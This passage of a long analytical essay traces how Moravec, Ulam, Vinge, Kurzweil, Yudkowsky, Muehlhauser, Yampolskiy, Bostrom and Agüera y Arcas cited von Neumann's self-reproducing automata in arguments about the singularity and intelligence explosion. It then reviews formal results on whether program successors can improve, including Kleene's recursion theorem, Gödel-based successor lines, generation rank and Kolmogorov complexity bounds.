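### *Mind Children* and the later essays

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast a world that people would share with their artificial descendants. The title refers to machines as the children of human minds. He explained the idea in *The Universal Robot* (1991), whose final stage is also called "Mind Children". He wrote that people have two kinds of heredity, one in their DNA and the other in the culture they pass on through language, books and machines. Once robots were fully intelligent, the cultural kind could continue without human bodies.

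The manuscript of *Mind Children* mentioned von Neumann, since *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a reviewer's notes from 1986, corrects the spelling of his name. The correction comes directly after a question about where engineers built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the reviewer also complained of "too much computer history". Moravec was therefore probably discussing von Neumann's work on computers, and the notes contain no evidence that he was using the theory of self-reproduction.

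Moravec's 1991 essay does not name von Neumann in its text or references. It cites the second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which Wiener set out his own method for copying machines. But Moravec cited the book as a source on early machines that imitated small nervous systems, such as turtle-like robots that found their way to a charging station.

In this essay, Moravec mainly asked whether machines could do without people. He described four generations of robots. The first would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from experience, the third would rehearse its actions in simulation, and the fourth would reason. Human programmers and researchers would do much of the work of building the early generations. Only the fourth, from about 2030 to 2040, could take over every essential task, including research and running companies. Production could then move into space, leaving the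 Earth as a nature preserve.

For a society of machines to maintain and replace itself, something like claim (1) has to hold, at least for the group as a whole. No single robot has to contain a universal constructor, just as no single person can make everything a human society needs. A self-sustaining society of machines wouldn't necessarily improve, and could keep building the same robots for centuries. Moravec expected the machines to evolve rapidly because they would also do the research, so his argument returns to claim (5).

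Moravec was more dramatic in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, which Elon University quotes in its collection of predictions. He said a small "seed colony" of robots would be enough to start an operation in space. If the company that owned it went out of business and left its research division there, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots are already superintelligent when the company fails, so their ability to reproduce explains how they continue without an owner, but not how they became intelligent.

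Moravec came closest to deriving improvement from reproduction in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He argued that as intelligent machines spread through space, a shrinking share of their territory would be empty frontier. They could no longer succeed just by expanding, and would have to make better use of the matter and space they already had. Competition would turn almost all activity into ever more efficient computation.

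This argument adds selection, which von Neumann's design lacks. When there is no room for another copy, a machine that does twice as much computing with the same matter has an advantage over one that only copies itself. Competition could therefore support claim (4), at least where efficient computing helps a machine survive. It could also support claim (5), but only if better designers win, and the NASA team's example of a factory that stops making useful goods shows that the winners may be good at something else. Moravec drew a comparison with the miniaturisation that had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators, but that improvement came from human engineers, not from competition between self-reproducing machines.

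## How have writers on the singularity and AI risk cited von Neumann?

Histories of the singularity often start with von Neumann, drawing on two separate sources. One is a sentence in a memorial article by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about technology. The other is von Neumann's own lectures on automata. Neither source shows him predicting that self-improving machines would bring about the singularity, though conflating them gives that impression.

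| | Ulam's recollection | The automata lectures |
|---|---|---|
| When von Neumann spoke | Ulam gives no date | September 1948 and December 1949 |
| Whose wording | Ulam's paraphrase | Von Neumann's own for 1948, with Burks's editing for 1949 |
| First printed | 1958 | 1951 and 1966 |
| What grows | The pace of technology and of changes in human life | The complication of machines built by machines |
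| The word later writers quote | "Singularity" | "Explosive" |

### Ulam's recollection

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, described his friend's life and work for the American Mathematical Society. He wrote that one of von Neumann's conversations was about how technology and the way people live were changing faster and faster. This made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which life in its familiar form "could not continue".

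In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by rising to infinity. The formula 1/(10 − t), with t in years, equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and has no value at ten years. A quantity that doubles every year also grows faster and faster, but it has a value at every date. Accelerating progress therefore need not lead to a singularity, and Ulam wrote only that progress seemed to be approaching one.

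On the next page, Ulam used another mathematical term when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, and a singularity can block it. The remark about technology may therefore have meant that people could no longer forecast human affairs from the past. But "could not continue" suggests something stronger, and Ulam didn't explain the phrase.

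The exact wording deserves little weight. Ulam uses no quotation marks for the conversation about technology, though just before this sentence he quotes von Neumann directly on his fear that people might lose interest in science. He also doesn't say which of them came up with "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called his first draft of the article "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

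The technology they had in mind may well have been nuclear energy. Ulam reports elsewhere in the article that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery. Von Neumann also speculated about using it to alter the circulation of the atmosphere and thereby the climate.

Ulam discusses the theory of automata thirty pages later, in a short section that refers readers to Shannon's article. He ranks the theory among von Neumann's most fertile ideas and expects it to help mathematicians describe organisms and the nervous system, but he doesn't connect it with the singularity. Ulam had suggested the grid on which von Neumann built his second model, so he would have been well placed to see a connection. That he doesn't mention one is fairly good evidence that the conversation was not about machines that build better machines.

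Even an exact record of the conversation would show only what von Neumann believed. Ulam says that von Neumann's political and military forecasts before and during the Second World War were mostly correct, but that after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

### How a paraphrase became a quotation

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did more than anyone else to popularise the term "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He quoted Ulam's sentence and correctly introduced it as a paraphrase, but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which Ulam had not said. He added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect".

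Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He therefore cited von Neumann as someone who had used the same word for something else. He turned to Good for the idea of runaway self-improvement, quoting at length his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's account of how the idea developed does not mention von Neumann's automata lectures.

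Vinge himself argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in less time. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. The comparison makes one large jump in speed plausible, but it gives little reason to expect each jump to produce another.

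Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Computer hardware would stop improving "because of our inability to automate the design work" needed for further improvements. Claim (5), that successors get better at designing successors, would then be false, whether or not machines can copy themselves. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence do not require a machine to build another machine: linking people more closely with computers and improving the human mind biologically.

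Later writers were less careful than Vinge. By January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* credited von Neumann with coining the term. It quoted most of Ulam's sentence as something von Neumann "spoke of" in the mid-1950s. This wrongly attributes Ulam's wording to von Neumann, and Ulam's article gives no date for the conversation. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a short magazine explainer, was more accurate. It named both men and said only that this "may be the first use" of the word in this sense.

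### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a much larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) traces the idea to von Neumann in the 1950s and Good in the 1960s. He is referring to von Neumann's remark as Ulam reported it. Von Neumann's lectures on self-reproducing machines date from the 1940s, and the passages people quote from them do not contain the word "singularity".

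Ulam's sentence also suits Kurzweil's meaning better than Vinge's. Williams reports in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition is close to what Ulam described, and it doesn't mention machines that design machines. Kurzweil supports the idea mainly with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he illustrates with long-term trends in computing, memory, communications and DNA sequencing.

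Trends of this kind are evidence of what human engineers have achieved. In his prologue, Kurzweil recalls that in the 1960s IBM brought out new computers every year, each cheaper and more powerful than the last. No IBM computer designed its successor, so this steady improvement did not depend on claim (5). Kurzweil expects machines to take over the design work eventually, but a trend produced by human engineers cannot show how fast computers will improve after that.

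Kurzweil also knew the automata theory. Freitas and Merkle, who had just published their long history of self-replicating machines, read his material on nanotechnology before publication. In that part of the book, he describes von Neumann's universal constructor as a forerunner of the molecular assembler, much as Drexler had. He used both sources for different purposes and did not derive the singularity from self-reproduction.

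Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, relied on neither source in his main arguments for runaway improvement. He developed the idea of a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself by rewriting its own code. In a chapter written around 2006, he cited Good's 1965 paper and argued that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast because it could rewrite the functions it thinks with, including those it uses for rewriting. In a longer analysis in 2013, he again started from Good and noted that many people had since questioned Good's word "unquestionably".

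Good's work was the right source for the idea of a seed AI. A seed AI has to work out which changes to its code would be improvements, and Good's machine can design machines. Von Neumann's machine could pass a rewritten tape to its offspring, but it has no part that could choose the changes.

### Muehlhauser's "very close"

Fewer writers cite the lectures directly. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk under the username lukeprog. He called von Neumann's remarks a precursor and wrote that von Neumann in 1949 "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion".

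He supported this with two extracts. The one from the 1948 lecture contains the complexity threshold and keeps von Neumann's "probably", but omits the preceding words, in which von Neumann called his results very crude steps. The one from the Illinois lectures is the "explosive" passage, including the condition "if properly arranged". It stops before the next paragraph, where von Neumann says that all this remains vague until somebody defines complication. Muehlhauser correctly dated the passage to 1949, but several later writers did not.

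Von Neumann came "very close" to the form of Good's idea but not to its mechanism, which is what would make an intelligence explosion likely or unlikely. His passage and Good's 1959 argument both have a threshold, a line of machines in which each exceeds its maker, and the word "explosive". But Good's machines improve on each other because each one designs the next, and von Neumann does not say in the passage where the better designs come from. In his worked-out model, they come from outside the machine or from accidents to the tape. He also said nothing in the passage about intelligence or the speed of the process.

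Muehlhauser made a stronger claim in a comment he posted under the timeline on 1 May 2012. He wrote that von Neumann, in the 1948 lecture, may have been the first to discuss explicitly the possibility of "machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves".

The comment has a much longer extract than the timeline. Muehlhauser quotes the workshop rule, the counterexample of living things, the admission that nobody had ever formulated "complication" clearly, and the "very crude steps". His boldest claim therefore comes with the most caveats. However, an ellipsis in the middle omits the design of the machine, including von Neumann's explanation that a larger product needs more instructions, which somebody has to supply. Without that explanation, a reader might easily suppose that the parent machine devises its more complicated offspring itself.

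Von Neumann also spoke of complication, not intelligence. If the extra device D is a clock, the offspring can tell the time and the parent cannot, so the offspring is more complicated in von Neumann's sense, but nobody would call it more intelligent. What Muehlhauser attributes to von Neumann does follow from the theory if the constructor can build intelligent automata at all, because an unintelligent machine with the right tape could then build one. But the word "explicitly" goes too far, because von Neumann never stated this conclusion in the lines that Muehlhauser quotes.

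Taylor and Dorin's history, *From Idea to Reality*, gives this reading some support. They write that von Neumann showed how machines could produce offspring "capable of performing more complex tasks than their parents". This is correct, but his design doesn't show anything beyond that.

In a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall explained why reaching the threshold at which a machine can build its equal would not be enough for unlimited self-improvement. Even if people can eventually build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI can presumably build another at the same level, it does not follow that either the people or the AI can improve themselves without limit. Hall's example concerns intelligence and von Neumann's machine concerns parts, but in both cases the ability to build an equal does not establish how far beyond that level a machine can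 go.

In November 2013, Muehlhauser added a better candidate for an early hint to the same comment thread. It is a line from Good's 1951 review of Hartree's book, and Good later cited that review as his first piece on the subject. Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold between being a person's intellectual inferior and superior if it "could do its own programming". This one sentence doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, but it concerns intelligence and a machine that does its designers' work. In both respects it is closer to the later idea than anything in von Neumann's two passages.

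### What a list of precursors claims

Defenders of such timelines can reply that a precursor only has to resemble the later idea, and that nobody offers von Neumann's remark as proof. This is a good reply for the timeline itself. Muehlhauser labeled separate ideas separately, listing Samuel Butler for the worry that machines would replace people, Turing for a quick takeover by thinking machines, and Good for the intelligence explosion proper. He referred readers to Vinge and Yudkowsky under Good's entry but to nobody under von Neumann's, which fits the evidence that neither writer built on von Neumann's lectures.

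But Muehlhauser also wanted the timeline to serve as a kind of evidence. When Wei Dai, another member of the forum, asked whether it was worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that the history could reduce hero worship and help people predict how often others independently reach conclusions about AI risk or an intelligence explosion. If several people reach a conclusion independently, that is some reason to take it seriously, or at least to think it a natural one. But this applies only if they reached the same conclusion, and of Butler, von Neumann, Turing and Good, only Good described an intelligence explosion.

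Another reader, Dmytry, objected that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where the timeline ends. Dmytry replied that people do not usually criticise a hypothesis until it becomes popular. Dmytry was right that the length of the list is weak evidence about how many people considered the idea and found it unconvincing, since most of them would have had no reason to write about it.

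Muehlhauser also cited von Neumann in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, written with Anna Salamon. They list the 1966 book among earlier discussions but don't explain what von Neumann discussed. The year is also misleading because it places him just after Good's 1965 paper, although he gave the lectures almost ten years before Good's first report on the subject.

### Yampolskiy's three authors of 1966

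The same problem of dates is more visible in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015). The paper begins with Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Yampolskiy writes that Good, Minsky and von Neumann "echoed" this approach, and finds it interesting that all three published on it in the same year, 1966. He then quotes each of them. The conference version of the paper (Yampolskiy, 2015) also quotes the "explosive" passage in full.

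The coincidence comes from the publication dates, since only Minsky's article was new in 1966. Von Neumann had spoken the quoted words in 1949, so he cannot have been echoing Turing's 1950 article. Turing's approach was also different. He proposed to educate a machine, whereas von Neumann's machine builds whatever its tape describes and learns nothing.

Like Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy keeps "if properly arranged" and leaves out the paragraph that follows. The passage he quotes states a conclusion about machines that build other machines, and von Neumann's argument for it is in the design he describes next. Yampolskiy says researchers still make "similar types of arguments" today, which suggests that the passage itself contains an argument for self-improving software. McMullin, by contrast, subtitled his talk on von Neumann and complexity "Vague, unscientific, and imperfect", von Neumann's own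 words for the notion of complication.

Yampolskiy raises the omitted caveat later in his paper, as an objection of his own. He points out that it is hard to tell whether a change to a general-purpose program is an improvement, since the new version may do better at one thing and worse at another, such as playing better chess but worse poker. Von Neumann had made nearly the same point in the lecture before the quoted passage, when he insisted that an automaton is good or bad only in relation to a particular milieu.

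Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires more than the passage describes. The system must get "better at getting better", and its improvements must become more substantial over time. A line of machines whose gains halve each time, as in the earlier table, could count as "explosive" in von Neumann's sense but would not meet Yampolskiy's definition. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Yudkowsky's 2013 analysis describes three possible courses for a self-improving AI, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", depending on how much each improvement returns. Under that classification, a line of machines with halving gains would fizzle.

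Later in the same paper, Yampolskiy wrote that even the possibility of recursively self-improving software was unproven, so it would be unfair to say he treated the passage as proof. He called it a fundamental open problem whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. The word "intentionally" matters because von Neumann had already shown that a machine can build a more capable one from a description it is given.

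Yampolskiy could have used von Neumann's design at one point in the paper, where he tries out an informal argument that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent". This closely resembles the workshop rule, and the earlier example of a machine that cannot calculate but builds one that can is a counterexample. The argument holds despite this counterexample only if whatever a machine can build counts as one of its abilities. In that case the conclusion is true by definition, and the offspring could still do things that the parent could not do alone.

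He also asks how small a self-improving program could be, and how intelligent it would need to be to start. He guesses roughly as intelligent as a human, though he does not rule out less. He does not mention von Neumann's guess of millions of parts, and he is right not to, because von Neumann was estimating how large a machine must be to build its equal.

### Bostrom's probes

Muehlhauser's timeline refers several times to a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, which became the best-known book on AI risk. Bostrom introduces the intelligence explosion with Good's 1965 paragraph. His own analysis of how fast it might happen compares the effort put into improving a system with how hard the system is to improve. That comparison concerns claim (6), the size and speed of the gains.

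Bostrom uses von Neumann's theory in a different part of the book, where he writes of "von Neumann probes", spacecraft that would travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. He uses them to estimate how much of the universe a technologically mature civilisation could reach. If each probe sent out two copies and then stopped, the thirty-seventh generation would number about 137 billion, comparable to the number of stars in the galaxy. None of these probes would need to be better than the first, so Bostrom's use of the theory requires only claim (1), that a machine can copy itself. He doesn't offer the probes as a reason to expect machines to become more intelligent.

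In 2026, Chan and colleagues and Tadepalli published estimates of whether AI research yields enough to keep speeding itself up. These estimates, described earlier, continue the line of argument from Good through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and do not use self-reproducing automata.

### Agüera y Arcas on life as computation

The most extensive recent use of the theory, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* (September 2025), has a different aim. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where he founded the Paradigms of Intelligence research group. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on the book, it begins with an idea credited to von Neumann, from around 1950, that general computation is at the heart of every living system.

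In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an article adapted from the book, Agüera y Arcas writes that von Neumann's machine reads coded instructions and carries them out, much as cells do with DNA. He argues that DNA is therefore literally a program. Cells compute noisily, with vast numbers of small parts working at once, but he points out that randomness and parallel processing are also common in computers.

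He also describes the 1994 simulation of von Neumann's machine. The body had 6,329 cells and the tape had 145,315, about 23 times as many. The machine took 63 billion time steps to make one copy, exactly as capable as the original. That would take about seventeen and a half hours on a computer running a million steps a second.

Agüera y Arcas and another Google executive, James Manyika, sometimes state the result more strongly than von Neumann did. In a passage that appears in Noema's *The Prospect of ‘More Than Human’ Intelligence*, they write that von Neumann realised a complex organism "would need to contain instructions for building itself", and that he had shown life to be "inherently computational". Von Neumann showed that a machine with a tape can reproduce. He never ruled out other methods, such as self-inspection, so he did not show that every complex organism needs a tape. Reading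 a list of building steps is also a much weaker ability than general computation, which Burks proposed only as an extra requirement.

The biology is better supported than these sentences. Biologists have found that cells contain a description that they both follow and copy, so it would be fair to say that life on Earth works as von Neumann's machine does. That claim rests on discoveries about DNA as well as on von Neumann's design.

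In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas traced intelligence to copying in a changing environment, especially one with other living things in it. Something that copies itself there does better if it can respond to its surroundings and predict them. This supplies the selection that von Neumann's scheme lacks, and so offers some support for claim (4), that successors do better at a task. The task here is survival, and the selection pressure is only as strong as the environment is demanding, so an organism in a steady environment may gain nothing from better prediction.

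Agüera y Arcas also explains growing complexity differently from von Neumann. *What Is Life?*, a short book that forms the first part of the larger one, argues that life becomes more complex through symbiosis, in which separate organisms come to depend on each other and eventually reproduce as one. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine becomes more complicated when a change to its tape adds or alters a device. Symbiosis would allow a larger step because both partners already work before they combine. If one machine can gather parts and another can calculate, a machine that joins their descriptions gets two tested devices at once, without a long series of lucky changes.

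In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev, a colleague of Agüera y Arcas, replaced the fixed rule that each cell follows in a simple cellular automaton with a small neural network. He trained the network until the cells together grew a chosen picture. A picture of a lizard could regrow its tail, its limbs and even its head. Von Neumann's machine lacked this ability to repair itself, but Mordvintsev chose the picture, and the trained network only restores it.

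Unlike many of von Neumann's other admirers, Agüera y Arcas thinks it makes no sense to wait for AI to reach a threshold of general intelligence or superintelligence. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the online version of the book's last chapter, he argues that AI is already general and that people are already superintelligent as a group. He expects performance to keep rising exponentially for some time, but regards this as a change of degree. He finds it defensible to say, as the writer Max Bennett does, that "the singularity already happened" a few thousand years ago, when language and writing allowed people to build on each other's technology. This use of the word is close to its meaning in Ulam's sentence, which was about changes in human life rather than superhuman machines.

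Agüera y Arcas places AI in a series that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called major evolutionary transitions. In each one, smaller units that could once reproduce alone join a larger whole and divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise. They listed eight, including the origin of chromosomes and of human language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities, industry and now AI, which he sees as a new partnership between people and machines.

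In the same chapter, Agüera y Arcas makes an argument that resembles the one for runaway improvement. He writes that the transitions are coming faster because better predictive models are also better learners. A better learner more readily brings about the next transition, which produces a still better learner. If this is right, it supports claim (5) and perhaps claim (6). He takes the idea from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who described similar transitions in the 1970s, rather than from von Neumann. He supports it with the ability of recent language models to pick up new tasks from a description.

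The evidence that transitions are speeding up is weak. There are only about a dozen in some four billion years, and Agüera y Arcas added the most recent ones himself. Counting farming, cities and steam engines separately, but the origin of all animals, plants and fungi as one transition, makes transitions seem more frequent in recent times. He denies that the pattern merely reflects how little we know about the distant past, but he gives no rule for deciding what counts as a transition, which makes their rate hard to measure.

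## What do later theorems say about machines that improve their successors?

Von Neumann could not settle whether machines would produce better machines, because he had no definition of "better". Later logicians and computer scientists defined it exactly, mostly for programs. They proved that a line of programs can improve forever by such a definition, and that a program can in principle choose its own improvements. None of these theorems shows that the gains would be large or keep growing, as claim (6) requires.

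### How a program can use its own description

The logician Stephen Kleene published his second recursion theorem in 1938. It applies to any program p that takes the text of a program as input. For every such p, there is a program q that does exactly what p would do if given the text of q. For instance, if p prints the number of characters in a text, then q prints its own length.

Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, proves the theorem by writing out the programs in a language with only five types of instruction. Slightly simplified, the argument has three steps:

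1. For any program text x, let d(x) be the text of a program that writes x into memory and then runs x with that copy as its input.
2. Let e be a program that takes a text x, works out d(x), and runs p on the result.
3. Let q be d(e). Running q means running e on the text of e. So e works out d(e), which is the text of q, and runs p on it.

The text of e appears twice in q, once as data to write down and once as instructions to run, much as von Neumann's machine both copies its tape and follows it.

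If p prints its input, then q prints itself. Freitas and Merkle give an English version, "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. They also reproduce a 101-byte C program from 1980 that prints itself. On one early home computer, two bytes were enough, but this case is as trivial as Burks's grid in which a cell turns on its neighbours, because the computer's LIST command displays whatever program is in memory.

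The recursion theorem also made von Neumann's result much easier to prove. In *Introduction to and Survey of Cellular Automata or Polyautomata Theory*, Smith (1976) reports a proof, about three pages long, that a general-purpose computer in a row of cells can reproduce itself without a universal constructor. Thatcher's version of the original proof took fifty pages.

But the theorem places no condition on what p does with the text. If p deletes every tenth character and prints the rest, then q prints a damaged version of itself. To get a q that prints a better version of itself, somebody has to supply a p that improves programs. The lecture notes *self reference* say that, by this theorem, machines "actually can be made self-aware". This is true in the sense that they can have access to their own text, but a program can have that access without being able to work out how to improve the text.

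### An introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the recursion theorem to construct a program that modifies itself. The program takes its own text, simulates it for a limited number of steps, scores the result with an evaluation function V, and changes the text with a modification function M. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish. The output is the text of the next program, which can do the same.

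They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself in this way without outside help only if it starts with this kind of structure. They call this the introspection threshold, by analogy with von Neumann's threshold. Crossing it, they add, does not guarantee rising performance, which depends on V and M among other things. This caveat is important because all the improvement comes from V and M, and the recursion theorem still applies if M makes every program worse.

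A system below the threshold could still produce better successors. The conjecture is about a self-contained system that can change every part of itself. An AI system could write the training code for a new model without a description of its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and his co-authors judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", but they present this as an assessment of how the models are built, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

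The same paper proves that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. Suppose, for example, that the old program always gives a wrong answer, and the new one runs another program, H, and gives the right answer once H stops. The new program is better only if H stops, and Turing proved that no program can work out, for every H, whether it stops.

This barrier is weaker than it may seem, since a designer only has to consider kinds of changes whose effects somebody can prove, rather than judge every possible program.

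### Successors that prove more theorems

If "better" means able to prove more theorems, a designer can guarantee improvement in every generation. Some accounts credit the logician John Myhill, who published *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* in 1964, with showing that a machine can start an endless line of successors, each better in this sense than the last. Whatever the exact form of his theorem, such a line can be constructed using only standard results.

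It is easy to write an endless series of different programs in which each prints the next, and Moss sets this as a classroom exercise. Program n can contain the number n, use the recursion theorem to obtain its own text, and print that text with n + 1 in place of n. No program in the series is better than the one before it.

The improvement comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a system of axioms includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove that it is consistent. The line goes as follows:

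1. Machine 0 lists the theorems that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic, a system called T₀ here.
2. It builds machine 1, which has one more axiom, "T₀ is consistent". The enlarged system is T₁.
3. Machine 1 builds machine 2, which also has the axiom "T₁ is consistent", and so on.

The standard axioms of arithmetic are true, so T₀ is consistent and the first new axiom is also true. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Each machine can therefore prove everything its parent could, plus at least one true statement its parent could not. This requires no outside data or lucky mutations.

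This is a positive answer to von Neumann's question (E), whether machines can build ever more efficient machines, if "more efficient" means able to prove a larger set of true statements in unlimited time. The later machines may be no faster, and the extra theorems may be useless. Claim (5) also requires machines to get better at designing successors, and these do not, because the millionth machine adds its axiom by the same rule as the first.

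Because the rule for adding axioms is fixed, a designer could replace the line of machines with a single program. The program would take T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on in turn, do a little work on each, and eventually list every theorem that any machine in the line would ever prove.

A larger set of theorems is also an improvement only if the axioms are true. Suppose the first machine uses the standard axioms plus the false axiom "the standard axioms are inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent. Its successor inherits these axioms and adds one stating that the parent's system is consistent, but the inherited axioms imply that the parent's system is inconsistent. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the successor can prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and therefore proves more theorems than any reliable machine could.

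### Generation rank

Engineers at the University of Michigan studied von Neumann's threshold by asking when a line of machines degenerates rather than improves. They presented their theory in a 2008 conference paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*. The journal version, published under the same title (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011), adds a simulated robot.

*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) describes the framework as a set of machines, a set of resources, and a generation function that gives what the machines make from the resources. Machines replicate themselves if, with suitable resources, the function returns the same machines.

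The definition is so general that mathematical functions can count as machines. In one of Gitik's examples, each function "builds" its derivative. The function eᵗ is its own derivative, so it reproduces itself. By contrast, t³ builds 3t², which builds 6t, which builds 6, which builds 0.

Generation rank measures a machine's reproductive capability. Kabamba and colleagues prove that in most cases this rank declines strictly and irreversibly from parent to offspring. They also prove that a machine can avoid this decline if and only if its rank meets a certain threshold.

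One simple way to understand the result is through a machine's rank, the greatest number of further generations it can start. If each function is a machine that produces its derivative, and zero does not count as a machine, then t³ has rank 3, 3t² has rank 2, 6t has rank 1 and 6 has rank 0, while eᵗ has unlimited rank. If there are only ten kinds of machine, any line with more than ten members must repeat a kind, and it can then repeat that cycle forever. A machine that can start ten further generations can therefore start any number, so ten is a high enough threshold.

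Kabamba and colleagues derive two other thresholds from this one. The information threshold is the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the complexity threshold is the length of its shortest description in a given language. Both can be calculated for a particular system, whereas von Neumann's figure of millions of parts was a guess.

One simulated example is a robot arm with two joints that assembles another arm from components. Reproduction succeeds if the components end up within an allowed distance of their proper places. Small errors in one arm can cause larger errors in the next. To use invented numbers, an error that starts at 0.1 millimetres in the first arm and doubles with each copy reaches 1.6 millimetres in the fifth, which is too large if the tolerance is 1 millimetre. In the simulation, errors eventually stopped reproduction unless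 the arms used sensors and feedback control. The calculated thresholds agreed with both outcomes.

This is a useful account of reliable copying, but it has little to do with intelligence. If rank is defined as the number of further generations a machine can start, a bacterium has unlimited rank and a chess computer that builds nothing has rank 0. Under this definition, no machine can build one of higher rank than itself, because if the offspring can start ten further generations, the parent can start eleven. The theory therefore accounts for the "degenerative" half of von Neumann's remark but not the "explosive" half.

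### What a program can add without outside information

Algorithmic information theory offers another measure, and by this one there is a limit to how far a line of programs can go. The algorithmic complexity of a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits.

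Suppose a fixed program P₁ prints P₂, which prints P₃, and so on, with no outside input and no randomness. Somebody who wants to describe Pₙ doesn't have to write it out. It is enough to give the shortest description of P₁, the number n, and a routine that runs each program and passes on the output until it reaches the nth. The routine has the same length for every n, so

complexity of Pₙ ≤ complexity of P₁ + log₂ n + overhead.

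When n is one million, it takes 20 binary digits to write. The overhead includes the routine and a mark showing where the number ends, and in one simple code the mark takes 12 bits. If P₁ needs 8,000 bits and the routine 500, the millionth program can be described in at most 8,532 bits. For the billionth program, the limit is 8,542 bits.

This is an exact version of the workshop rule. In the earlier count of parts, the offspring had more parts and abilities than its parent but almost no more information.

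The computer scientist Matt Mahoney applied the bound to self-improving software. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a simulation in which agents improve themselves without outside information or an external test of fitness. Three months later, in *A model of RSI*, he announced that he had written a "rather trivial" program of this kind. Another member replied that a program rewriting itself was "only an illusion", because the changes could equally count as changes to its data.

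Yampolskiy sets out Mahoney's formal definition of self-improvement, in which each program prints its successor and each successor scores higher on a fixed goal. A trivial sequence of programs can satisfy this definition. If the goal is to output large numbers, the first program can multiply its input by 1, the next by 2, the next by 3, and so on. The programs improve forever, but only the multiplier changes, and in the millionth program it has 20 binary digits.

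Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that self-improving software could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge. That conclusion is too strong if knowledge includes everything a program can work out, because the bound limits the length of the program's shortest description, not what the program can do. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end, though it would take far too long to be useful. A successor that found good moves in a second would be much more capable in practice, even if its shortest description were no longer than the original's.

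The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes both parts of this reply. A universal program, which can run any other program given as data, has a fixed complexity but can simulate programs of any complexity. A machine that somebody builds may also run much faster than a simulation of that machine. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* likewise warns against confusing the mathematical sense of "complexity" with the everyday picture of a huge machine full of gears.

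The bound also stops applying once programs take in outside information. If each program reads 1,000 bits of new data, its successor can be up to about 1,000 bits more complex. Random changes add information too. Specifying one digit on a tape of 11,000 binary digits takes about 13.4 bits, so flipping three random digits can add more than the 32 bits needed to write the generation number and its end mark at the millionth generation.

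The limit therefore does not apply to von Neumann's mutations, but the information they add may not be useful. A tape of coin flips has nearly the highest possible complexity, but it will almost certainly build nothing that works. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) makes the related point that the capacity for inheritable mutation, which von Neumann required of a self-reproducer, might not lead to greater complexity, "nor even to any evolution at all".

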